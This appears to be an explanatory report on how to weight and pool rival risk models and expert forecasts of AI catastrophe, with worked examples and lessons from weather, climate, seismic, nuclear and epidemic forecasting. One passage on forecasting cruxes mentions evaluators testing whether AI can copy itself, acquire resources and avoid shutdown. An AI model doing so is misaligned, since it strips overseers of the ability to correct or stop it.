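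Models are seldom exact copies of each other, so an analyst has to decide which ones to group together. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes work by Durlauf and colleagues that spreads the prior weight evenly over economic theories instead of over individual models. An analyst of AI risk could do the same with theories of how an attack unfolds. Two models with the same attack steps but inputs from different experts would then count as one theory, even though their inputs might be quite independent. The choice can also affect some conclusions more than others. In one economic comparison, different priors of this kind gave about equally good predictions but led to very different conclusions about which factors belonged in the model.

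### When no model is right

A model's posterior weight is the probability that it is right, assuming one of the models is. If none is, the weights still add up to one. Yao and colleagues explain that as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging will put all the weight on the model closest to the truth, meaning the one that predicts the data best on average.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.03, and 1,000 uses produce 30 failures. None of the three sources gives 0.03. The 0.01 source fits the data best, and the data favour it over the 0.10 source by more than ten billion to one. The averaged forecast is therefore 0.01, a third of the true rate. The between-model variance has also fallen almost to zero, so reporting it as the uncertainty would make the wrong forecast look settled.

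Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with bell curves. They drew data from a curve centred on 3.4 and used eight candidate curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian model averaging concentrated the weight on the curve centred on 3. With the sample fixed at 15 data points, adding more copies of the curve centred on 4 shifted weight towards that curve and made the averaged predictions worse.

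### Other ways to set the weights

*Stacking* chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on data that the models had not seen. For each of n past observations, the analyst fits every model to the other observations and notes the probability p₋ᵢ(yᵢ | k) that it gives to the observation left out. The analyst then chooses weights, none negative and adding up to one, that maximise

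(1/n) Σᵢ log [Σₖ wₖ p₋ᵢ(yᵢ | k)]

Stacking scores the blended forecast, so no model has to be right. With 30 failures in 1,000 uses, stacking picks weights that bring the blended forecast to 0.03, for example 7/9 on the source that forecasts 0.01 and 2/9 on the source that forecasts 0.10. Adding an exact copy of a model makes no new blends possible, and in the bell-curve test Yao and colleagues found that extra copies left stacking's predictions unchanged.

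A weighted mixture still cannot reproduce a truth that arose in some other way, a point Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. For example, no mixture of the three sources could exceed 0.10, even if the true failure rate were 0.20. Stacking is also unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor when there were fewer than five observations per model parameter.

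For AI safety, stacking has a more serious weakness when there are no failures. The blend that best predicts a clean record is the one with the lowest chance of failure, so stacking gives all the weight to the source that puts that chance at 0.001, whether there have been 100 clean uses or only one. An analyst can add a penalty for extreme weights, but then the penalty largely determines the answer.

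Equal weights, wₖ = 1/K for K models, need no data. For judgement weights, wₖ = qₖ, the assessor chooses and defends each qₖ. The table applies each method to the three-source example after 100 clean uses. Its judgement weights come from an imaginary assessor who thinks the 100 uses were too easy to tell us much.

| Method | Weights on 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 | Mean risk per use |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.712, 0.288, 0.00002 | 0.0036 |
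| Stacking | 1, 0, 0 | 0.001 |
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.037 |
| Judgement | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0235 |

Every row uses the same sources and record, yet the highest mean is 37 times the lowest. Anyone who publishes an averaged risk therefore needs to publish the weights and the reasons for them.

Bayesian model averaging is the best choice when one of the models is probably close to the truth, the prior weights are defensible, and the data come from the same kind of use that the forecast covers. Even then, the gains may be modest. In a tutorial on the method, Hoeting and colleagues tested it on patients with a liver disease. Of the patients it placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that chose a single model. Draper noted in a comment on the tutorial that each figure has a standard error of five or six percentage points, so the advantage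 could be due to chance.

Stacking is preferable when none of the models is likely to be right but there are many relevant outcomes, including failures. It helps most when the models differ. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) advises against stacking a long list of weak models and recommends carefully building a few good ones.

Equal weights suit a small set of distinct models when there are no relevant data and no good reason to prefer one. They are a poor choice when the data have nearly ruled a model out, as the clean uses did with the 0.10 source. They also give influence to whoever decides what counts as a separate model.

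Judgement is most useful when the assessor knows something missing from the record, such as a change in the system or a route to harm that one model leaves out. In his reanalysis of the 1980 oil forecasts, Draper weighted the ten models equally and the twelve scenarios by judgement. He gave the central scenario 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04, depending on how many unusual conditions it required.

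The 90% range for the 1986 price widened to about $20–92 a barrel. The actual price of $13 was still just below the 1st percentile, though Draper argues it was no longer out of the question. He reached similar conclusions with other scenario weights. Most of the forecasts lay between $30 and $60, so no reasonable choice of weights could have brought the average near $13.

Sometimes an analyst can avoid the choice by building one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases, which Yao and colleagues prefer where it is practical. In the two-step attack model, the chance of completing the second step, given the first, is 0.1 if the steps are independent and 1 if they are fully linked. A single model can treat that chance as an unknown input with any value from 0.1 to 1.

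### Averaging models of AI risk

In 2026, a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance moved towards a consensus that several models of AI risk are needed. Jackson and colleagues, who reported on the workshop, give two reasons. The first is that different decisions need different models. A model that shows clearly whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguards work best. The second is that the uncertainty is so deep that keeping several models with slightly different assumptions and comparing their results "may be the most principled and defensible path forward".

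They suggest averaging the results, and point to climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated forecasts. Unlike weather forecasters, forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot check their models against new outcomes every day. Without data that bear on the models, every likelihood Lₖ is the same and cancels out of the formula, so wₖ = πₖ and the weights would be prior judgements.

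The absence of a catastrophe so far hardly changes the models' weights, because ten years without one are likely even under a model with a yearly risk of 0.01. The record also comes from past systems, and later ones may be far more capable.

This proposal is especially vulnerable to the problem of near-copies, because its models differ only slightly in their assumptions. Workshop participants also considered whether research groups could share components, such as standard lists of attackers' steps. That would save work and make the results easier to compare. But if three of four models share the same steps, equal weighting gives three quarters of the weight to one view of how attacks happen. Dividing the weight first among causal theories, and then among the models within each, would reduce the problem.

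Without outcomes to update them, the weights would at least not concentrate on the least wrong model. The average would still lie within the range of the models' estimates, and could not account for a danger that all of them omit. Internal checks can help an assessor set the weights. The workshop suggested testing how much a model's result changes when its inputs change, and whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes these tests is less fragile, but it may still be wrong.

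There is therefore a stronger case for keeping several models than for reducing them to one average. Jackson and colleagues note that models with very different estimates of yearly damage may still rank safeguards in the same order. If safeguard A prevents more expected harm than safeguard B in every model, it also does so in every weighted average of them, so people can rank the two without agreeing on the weights.

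When models rank two safeguards differently, an analyst can calculate the weight at which the preferred safeguard changes. Suppose one model estimates that safeguard A would prevent $4 million of damage a year and safeguard B $1 million, while another estimates $10 million for A and $40 million for B. B prevents more damage on average if the second model has a weight above 1/11, or about 9%. People who give that model a weight anywhere from 20% to 80% can therefore agree on B while still disagreeing about the risk.

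## How should the probabilities of experts who disagree be combined?

When experts disagree, the combined probability can depend as much on the rule for combining their answers as on the answers themselves. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.25, the average is 0.126. The geometric mean of their odds, another common choice, gives a probability of 0.018, about one-seventh of the average. The appropriate rule depends on why the experts disagree.

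### How far apart the experts are

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, experts on the risks and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

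The groups differed most about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years were 12% and 2.13%. The participants worked together and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group moved the other much. They agreed more about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than either group expected.

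Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33% and looked for reasons to doubt the tournament's results. He suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, in which they also discussed a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

The institute designed its study of sceptical and concerned forecasters partly to test this idea. It recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

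The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which one person from each side tried to summarise the other's views. Their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 barely moved:

| Group | Median at start | Mean at start | Range at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
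|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Part of the small convergence therefore came from the news rather than the discussion.

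### Which questions explained the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, might change people's minds about 2100. They collected forecasts on the most promising few dozen. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

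Learning whether METR finds these abilities would do little to narrow the disagreement between two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Blake would raise the estimate to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them further apart. If it didn't, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would fall to 19.4%. In expectation, their gap would narrow from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

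The sceptics had to expect only small changes in their probabilities. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot think they are more than 10% likely to raise that figure above 1% later. If they did, their probability today would have to be above 0.1%.

The two groups also trusted different people. Another crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if the researchers did so and rise to 32% if they didn't. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1% either way.

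Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive explained almost none of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

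Some of the disagreement came from the difficulty of killing every last person. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with the 250-fold difference between 0.1% and 25%.

### Larger and newer panels

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction. One version asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. Another asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10% and the mean about 19%. The second event is a special case of the first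 and cannot be more likely, so a difference of this size can come from wording alone.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly questions about AI, on subjects such as its share of electricity use and of working hours. Across all the questions on which experts could express their own uncertainty, that uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for the other 51%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on the whole, so the disagreement did not follow professional lines. Experts still disagreed widely on some questions. For example, a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter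 gave it less than 30%.

The panel's survey of May and June 2026 turned to catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

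Going by these medians, a person certain of slow progress and a person certain of rapid progress would give probabilities for the risk by 2100 that differ by a factor of five. That is far less than the gap between the sceptics and the concerned, though the outcome here is also less extreme. For smaller disasters, the earlier order of the groups reversed, with superforecasters giving a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

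### Rules for combining forecasts

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies the sources' odds, each raised to the power of its weight. For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, this gives the geometric mean of the odds:

linear pool: p = Σ wₖpₖ

logarithmic pool: p/(1 − p) = Π [pₖ/(1 − pₖ)]^wₖ

The *median* is the middle forecast, or halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. A *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. *Extremizing* moves a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than one. The table uses a factor of 1.73, which theorists have derived as the best choice in one worst-case setting.

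| Rule | 0.001 and 0.25 | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.126 | 0.037 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Median | 0.126 | 0.010 |
| Trimmed mean, without highest and lowest | not possible | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized | 0.00098 | 0.00037 |

The rules rest on different assumptions about what the sources know. The linear pool needs no assumption about shared evidence if exactly one source is right and each source's weight is its probability of being right. The logarithmic pool makes most sense when the sources have seen much the same evidence and each one's log-odds are a noisy reading of it, so that errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Using the median or the trimmed mean assumes that extreme forecasts are more likely to reflect mistakes than knowledge.

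Extremizing assumes that the sources hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each finds an independent clue that favours an event by 4 to 1. Each reports 0.8. Someone who had both clues would have odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Doubling the log-odds gives this answer, while every other rule in the table gives 0.8 or leaves the result undefined. If both analysts had found the same clue, the right answer would be 0.8.

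Extremizing can produce large errors for rare events. Suppose the two analysts start at 1%, and independent clues raise each one's estimate to 4%. Together, the clues justify about 15%. Doubling the log-odds gives 0.17%, about 85 times too low, because it moves the forecast away from 50%. The correct adjustment moves it away from the analysts' shared starting point. In both columns of the table, extremizing gives a figure below the most optimistic source's, even though nothing in the examples suggests that the sources have independent reasons for optimism.

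The median is unaffected by how far away the extreme forecasts are, so it can depend on very few people. At the end of the two-group study, no sceptic was above 2% and no concerned participant was below 2.4%. The median of all 22 forecasts was therefore 2.2%, halfway between two people's forecasts, while the mean was 12%. Both figures also depend on the decision to recruit 11 people for each side. The researchers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the groups' sizes don't show how common each view is among experts.

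Another drawback of medians is that they need not add up to 100% when each expert divides 100% among several scenarios. Murphy and colleagues report averages for such questions and medians for most others.

### Rival hypotheses or shared evidence

The linear pool treats the experts as rival hypotheses, like the models in a mixture. The logarithmic pool has the advantage that, when experts agree on the strength of new evidence, it gives the same result whether they pool first or update first. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. Suppose both experts learn of a worrying test result and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the sceptic goes from 0.001 to 0.0099 and the concerned expert from 0.25 to 0.77. The logarithmic pool of these new forecasts is 0.154, and multiplying the odds of the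 old pool by ten also gives a probability of 0.154.

The equally weighted linear pool gives different answers depending on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Averaging the updated forecasts gives 0.39, whereas updating the original average gives 0.59. The difference arises because the weights stayed equal when they should have changed. The concerned expert thought the worrying result about three times as likely as the sceptic did, so Bayesian model averaging would raise that expert's weight from 50% to 76%. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 0.59. An analyst who thinks one of the experts is right should want this change in weights. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order, but it does so with fixed weights.

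The logarithmic pool also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the sceptic's 0.001 consists of 0.0001 for extinction and 0.0009 for a collapse of civilisation, while the concerned expert's 0.25 consists of 0.249 for extinction and 0.001 for collapse. Pooling the three outcomes (extinction, collapse or neither) and then adding the first two gives 0.007, whereas pooling the 0.001 and 0.25 directly gives 0.018. The linear pool gives 0.126 either way. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* surveys pooling rules by the formal conditions they satisfy and the goals they serve.

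### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds recommend it as the default for combining people's overall judgements. They value its consistency under new evidence and its sensitivity to differences between small probabilities. The average barely changes if one expert's forecast is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, although an expert who says one in a million is claiming to know much more. Supporters also cite two large comparisons, on questions that have since resolved, in which the geometric mean was more accurate than both the average and the median.

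Critics of the geometric mean of odds answer with cases in which one forecaster may simply be wrong. In one case, two surveyors inspect a holiday home. One puts the chance that it will collapse tonight at 50%, and the other puts it at one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in three million, which makes the house look safe. The average probability is 25%, and few people would want to stay there without finding out what worried the first surveyor. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a milder case, in which two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10% and the person asking has no idea which to trust. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

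Very low forecasts can lower the logarithmic pool by an amount that is hard to justify. If ten people say 0.10 and an eleventh says one in a billion, the pool falls from 0.10 to 0.020. If the eleventh says one in a million instead, the pool is 0.037. The lowest forecast among the sceptics changed by the same factor of a thousand during the two-group study, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish the two figures. A single forecast of zero makes the pool zero. The average has the opposite weakness, since one high forecast can keep it from falling. Among 22 forecasters, one who says 0.55 keeps the average at 0.025 or higher, whatever the others say.

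When forecasters give similar probabilities, the outcomes cannot easily show whether it is better to average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds, because the two rules give nearly the same answer. For forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.30 and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.29. Testing the rules would require questions on which forecasts differ a hundredfold or more. If one of the two rules gave the true rate, the outcomes of some 20 to 40 questions with forecasts split between 0.001 and 0.25 would, on average, favour it over the other by twenty to one. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes. The evidence on extremizing is also unsettled, since published estimates of the best factor range from about 1.2 to 3.9.

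The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Some supporters of the geometric mean accept the arithmetic mean for combining forecasts from models whose assumptions cannot all be true. The remaining question is whether the sceptical and concerned experts are more like people who interpret the same evidence with random errors or more like models with incompatible assumptions.

### Evidence, priors and long arguments

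If the two groups held different evidence, sharing it should have narrowed their disagreement. In a survey at the end of the project, each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement, though they allow that deeper understanding might take longer. Extremizing is therefore hard to defend here, because it assumes that the forecasters still have separate evidence to combine. The same caution applies to language models trained on much the same text.

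The groups may instead have started from different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether extinction or survival alongside smarter machines was the extraordinary claim.

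Evidence that both groups interpret the same way multiplies their odds by the same number. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics', and no amount of such evidence would change that ratio. A pooled probability then mostly reflects how much the analyst trusts each group's starting point.

The third possibility is that the groups trust long arguments to different degrees. Sceptics often reasoned that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. If there are six such steps and each has a 32% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. Some concerned participants argued instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are six of those and each has a 95% chance, the chance of extinction is about 26%. Multiplying six probabilities can therefore produce either group's forecast, depending on whether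 the forecaster breaks extinction or survival into steps.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen, so the concerned group's long arguments may come from its position and not from a general taste for theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too. The institute does not know whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. The superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and several concerned participants also had good short-term records.

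*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, attributes disagreement about existential risk mainly to differing premises about cause and effect. The two sides differ over how much of a complex system's behaviour people can design and how much emerges on its own.

If the disagreement is mainly about priors or which arguments to trust, the two groups resemble rival models, and the linear pool is the better choice. A view's weight shouldn't depend on how many people hold it, just as near-copies of a model shouldn't add to that model's weight. An analyst who doesn't want to choose weights can report each group's figure separately, or use ranges such as those given by the Belief and Plausibility measures in CSET's brief.

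The choice of rule matters even more when one view gets a small weight. If the concerned group's 0.25 gets a weight of 10% and the sceptics' 0.001 gets 90%, the linear pool gives 0.026 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.0018. Someone who gives the concerned group a one-in-ten chance of being right should therefore put the risk at about 2.6%, or 26 times the sceptics' figure.

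## What have weather, climate, earthquake and epidemic forecasters learned about combining models?

Weather, climate, earthquake and epidemic forecasters all combine rival models. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and epidemic forecasters within weeks. Climate scientists may wait decades, and engineers who design nuclear plants to withstand earthquakes may never see the shaking they plan for. Where outcomes arrive quickly, the combined forecast has usually beaten most or all of the individual forecasts. But how much the models disagreed has been a poor guide to the size of the error, and averaging has helped little when most models were wrong in the same direction.

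### Weather: why the spread is too narrow

Weather centres often make several forecasts for the same day, together called an ensemble, by running a computer model of the atmosphere from different starting conditions or with different physics. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) compared 48-hour temperature forecasts from a five-member University of Washington ensemble with measurements from the Pacific Northwest between January and June 2000. All five members used the same regional model, but each started from a different analysis of the current weather. Three of these came from the main US forecasting centre, one from Canada's and one from the US Navy.

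If the five forecasts and the measurement were random draws from one distribution, the measurement would lie between the lowest and highest forecasts four times in six, or 67% of the time. It did so only 29% of the time. For air pressure the figure was 54%.

The ensemble was too narrow because its spread reflected only the variance between models, and all five runs could be wrong together, for example because they shared the same simplified physics. By a rough calculation, the spread captured only about 14% of the total variance. The lowest and highest forecasts were 2.5°C apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1°C if the forecasts follow a bell curve. A 90% range needed to be 9.6°C wide to have the right coverage, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.9°C.

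Raftery and colleagues restored the missing part by correcting each forecast for its past bias, drawing a bell curve around it and taking a weighted average of the five curves. They fitted the weights and the width of the curves to the previous 25 days of forecasts and measurements. The table compares the result with the raw ensemble and with a range based only on the temperatures recorded over the whole period:

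| Range | Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Average width (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest forecast | 67% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 67% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 90% | 90% | 9.6 |
| Recorded temperatures only | 90% | 90% | 28.3 |

The match at 90% slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers tried training periods of 10 to 60 days on the same forecasts they used to report the results, and coverage reached exactly 90% at 25 days. The choice of training period is unlikely to explain much of the improvement from 29% to 67%. Accuracy improved less. The average error fell from 2.45°C for the best raw forecast to 2.26°C for the combined one, and just correcting the best raw forecast for bias reduced its error to 2.32°C.

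The weights also accounted for a near-copy among the members. In one example, the member with the third-lowest error received a weight of only 0.03 because its forecasts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with those of two other members that relied on the same centre. Leaving it out hardly changed the results, and the university dropped it in August 2000. Under the usual form of Bayesian model averaging, adding a near-copy would have increased the total weight on its family of models. Raftery and colleagues avoided this by choosing the weights that made the blended forecast fit best, which is nearly the same as stacking.

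### How far disagreement predicts error

In short-range weather ensembles, days with more disagreement between forecasts tended to have larger errors, but the relationship was weak to moderate. In the Washington ensemble, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts had a correlation with the error of the average forecast of 0.18 for temperature and 0.42 for pressure. Squaring these correlations shows that the gap accounted for about 3% of the day-to-day variation in temperature error and 18% in pressure error. Other studies found correlations of about 0.4, and in one case up to 0.6.

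In June 2000, an ensemble of five forecasts was made of the temperature in Packwood, Washington. Two forecasts were about 11°C and the other three were between 17 and 19°C. The weighted mean of the corrected forecasts was about 15°C, which no member of the ensemble had predicted. The actual temperature was just over 19°C, higher than all five raw forecasts. The combined distribution had a hump for each group of forecasts, and its 90% range included the actual temperature.

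### Climate: three sources of uncertainty

Climate scientists can work out where their models' disagreement comes from, even though they cannot retrain the models' weights every 25 days on temperatures for 2090 that nobody has observed yet. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) analyzed 15 global climate models under three scenarios of future emissions, for a total of 45 temperature projections.

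They fitted a smooth curve to each projection and divided the variance into three parts. Internal variability is the variance of the projections around their curves, which represents natural fluctuations. Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' curves under the same scenario. Scenario uncertainty is the variance between the scenarios' average curves. The method assumes that the three parts do not interact, so they add up to the total variance.

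For ten-year average temperatures in individual regions, the largest part changes with time:

| Decade ahead | Main sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| First | Internal variability makes up 40–60% of the total in most regions |
| Fourth | Model uncertainty is largest almost everywhere, and over 70% of the total at high latitudes |
| Ninth | Scenario uncertainty is largest over much of the globe, but model uncertainty still leads at high latitudes |

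Natural fluctuations stay about the same size over time, while the models' projections diverge. Differences in emissions take longer to affect temperature because the climate responds slowly, and the three emissions scenarios gave almost the same global temperatures until about 2025. Relative to the expected warming since 2000, total uncertainty is lowest about 40 years ahead, when the warming is large compared with natural fluctuations but the scenarios have not yet diverged much.

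The split shows which kind of research could help. Better climate models can reduce model uncertainty, but not uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Forecasters of AI risk could similarly separate the question of how dangerous a system would be under a given policy from the question of which policy governments will choose. In climate terms, the three concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates because of the public response to AI risk changed their scenario rather than their model.

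The estimated size of each part depends on the method. Cox and Stephenson, who used a much simpler climate model in an earlier analysis, put the uncertainty from natural fluctuations 40 years ahead at about 40% of the expected warming. Hawkins and Sutton put it at about 10%. They regard all three of their uncertainty estimates as probable lower limits. They chose the 15 models because results were available for all three scenarios, and these models did not cover every possibility consistent with past observations. They measured the spread of the projections, which may differ from the size of the errors.

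### One vote per model?

Hawkins and Sutton used one run from each model so that models with many runs would not count more. They also gave less weight to models that simulated too much or too little warming by 2000, though this made little difference. Neither step accounted for the models' common ancestry.

Climate research groups borrow code from one another, for example to simulate the oceans or sea ice, and often build new models by revising old ones. Some groups also contribute several versions of the same model. Related models tend to make related errors, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 independent ones. If the errors of every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 15 would be about as accurate as the average of two independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not improve it beyond that.

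Supporters of weighting all models equally argue that there is no agreed measure of which models are best. A model that reproduces past rainfall well may still be poor at predicting future warming, and badly chosen weights can be worse than equal ones. Critics reply that equal weighting favours whichever family of related models is largest. A compromise is to reduce a model's weight if it fits past observations badly or closely resembles other models. But two models may resemble each other because both are close to the truth, and the compromise would still reduce their weight.

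### Earthquakes: weighted branches

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know the yearly chance of shaking strong enough to damage it. Seismologists often disagree about how active the nearby faults are and how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake. They can set out these disagreements in a *logic tree*. Each disputed question is a fork, and each possible answer is a branch with a weight, usually based on expert judgement. The weights at each fork add up to one.

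A complete path through the tree is one forecasting model, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path. Each path includes the randomness of earthquakes in its own calculation, while the forks represent ignorance. In an invented example, experts give a weight of 0.6 to a quiet fault and 0.4 to an active one. They also give 0.7 to an equation that predicts weak shaking and 0.3 to one that predicts strong shaking:

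| Path | Weight | Yearly chance of damaging shaking | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet fault, weak shaking | 0.42 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Quiet fault, strong shaking | 0.18 | 5 in 100,000 | 19% |
| Active fault, weak shaking | 0.28 | 4 in 100,000 | 23% |
| Active fault, strong shaking | 0.12 | 20 in 100,000 | 50% |

The mean is 4.8 in 100,000, and half of it comes from a path with only 12% of the weight. The tree also shows that the choice of shaking equation matters most, changing the risk by a factor of five, compared with four for the fault's activity.

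The mean is a linear pool, so it treats the branches at each fork as mutually exclusive. But seismologists may have fitted several of the competing equations to many of the same earthquake records.

Engineers can seldom use outcomes to correct the weights they give to earthquake models, and the same is true of models of rare AI failures. If the yearly chance of damaging shaking at each site is 1 in 10,000, engineers who observe 100 sites for 50 years should expect an average of only 0.5 events.

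### Nuclear safety: what the model leaves out

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on reactor risk studies distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. One of these, *parameter uncertainty*, is doubt about an input, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts can carry this uncertainty through the calculation with Monte Carlo simulation.

*Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how operators will behave in an emergency. Analysts can repeat the calculation with another reasonable assumption and see whether the decision would change, without assigning weights to the assumptions. If a plant meets its safety target under every reasonable assumption, the regulator doesn't need to decide which one is right.

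*Completeness uncertainty* concerns whatever the study leaves out. Analysts can sometimes put an upper bound on the risk from a known omission, such as fires. They cannot calculate the risk from a kind of accident nobody has thought of, so regulators also require safety margins and several layers of protection.

This third kind is a particular problem for AI. Jackson and colleagues trace modern risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of diagrams that break an accident down into smaller failures, each with its own probability. The approach works if engineers can identify most possible failures in advance. They often can for a reactor with well-understood parts, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that are hard to list, and some of its errors may be hard to notice.

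### Epidemics: steady averages and missed turning points

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test of combined forecasts. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a public forecast hub. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

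Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. They tested 26 single models, a combined forecast and a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level. Their score penalised forecast ranges that were wide or missed the outcome.

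The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline, only slightly better than the best single model's 37%. But nobody knew beforehand which model would do best, and different models led in different phases of the pandemic. Nine of the 26 single models did no better than the baseline over the whole period.

The combined forecast's strength was its consistency. It was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location, though it made the best prediction less often than any other model. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for three of the individual models.

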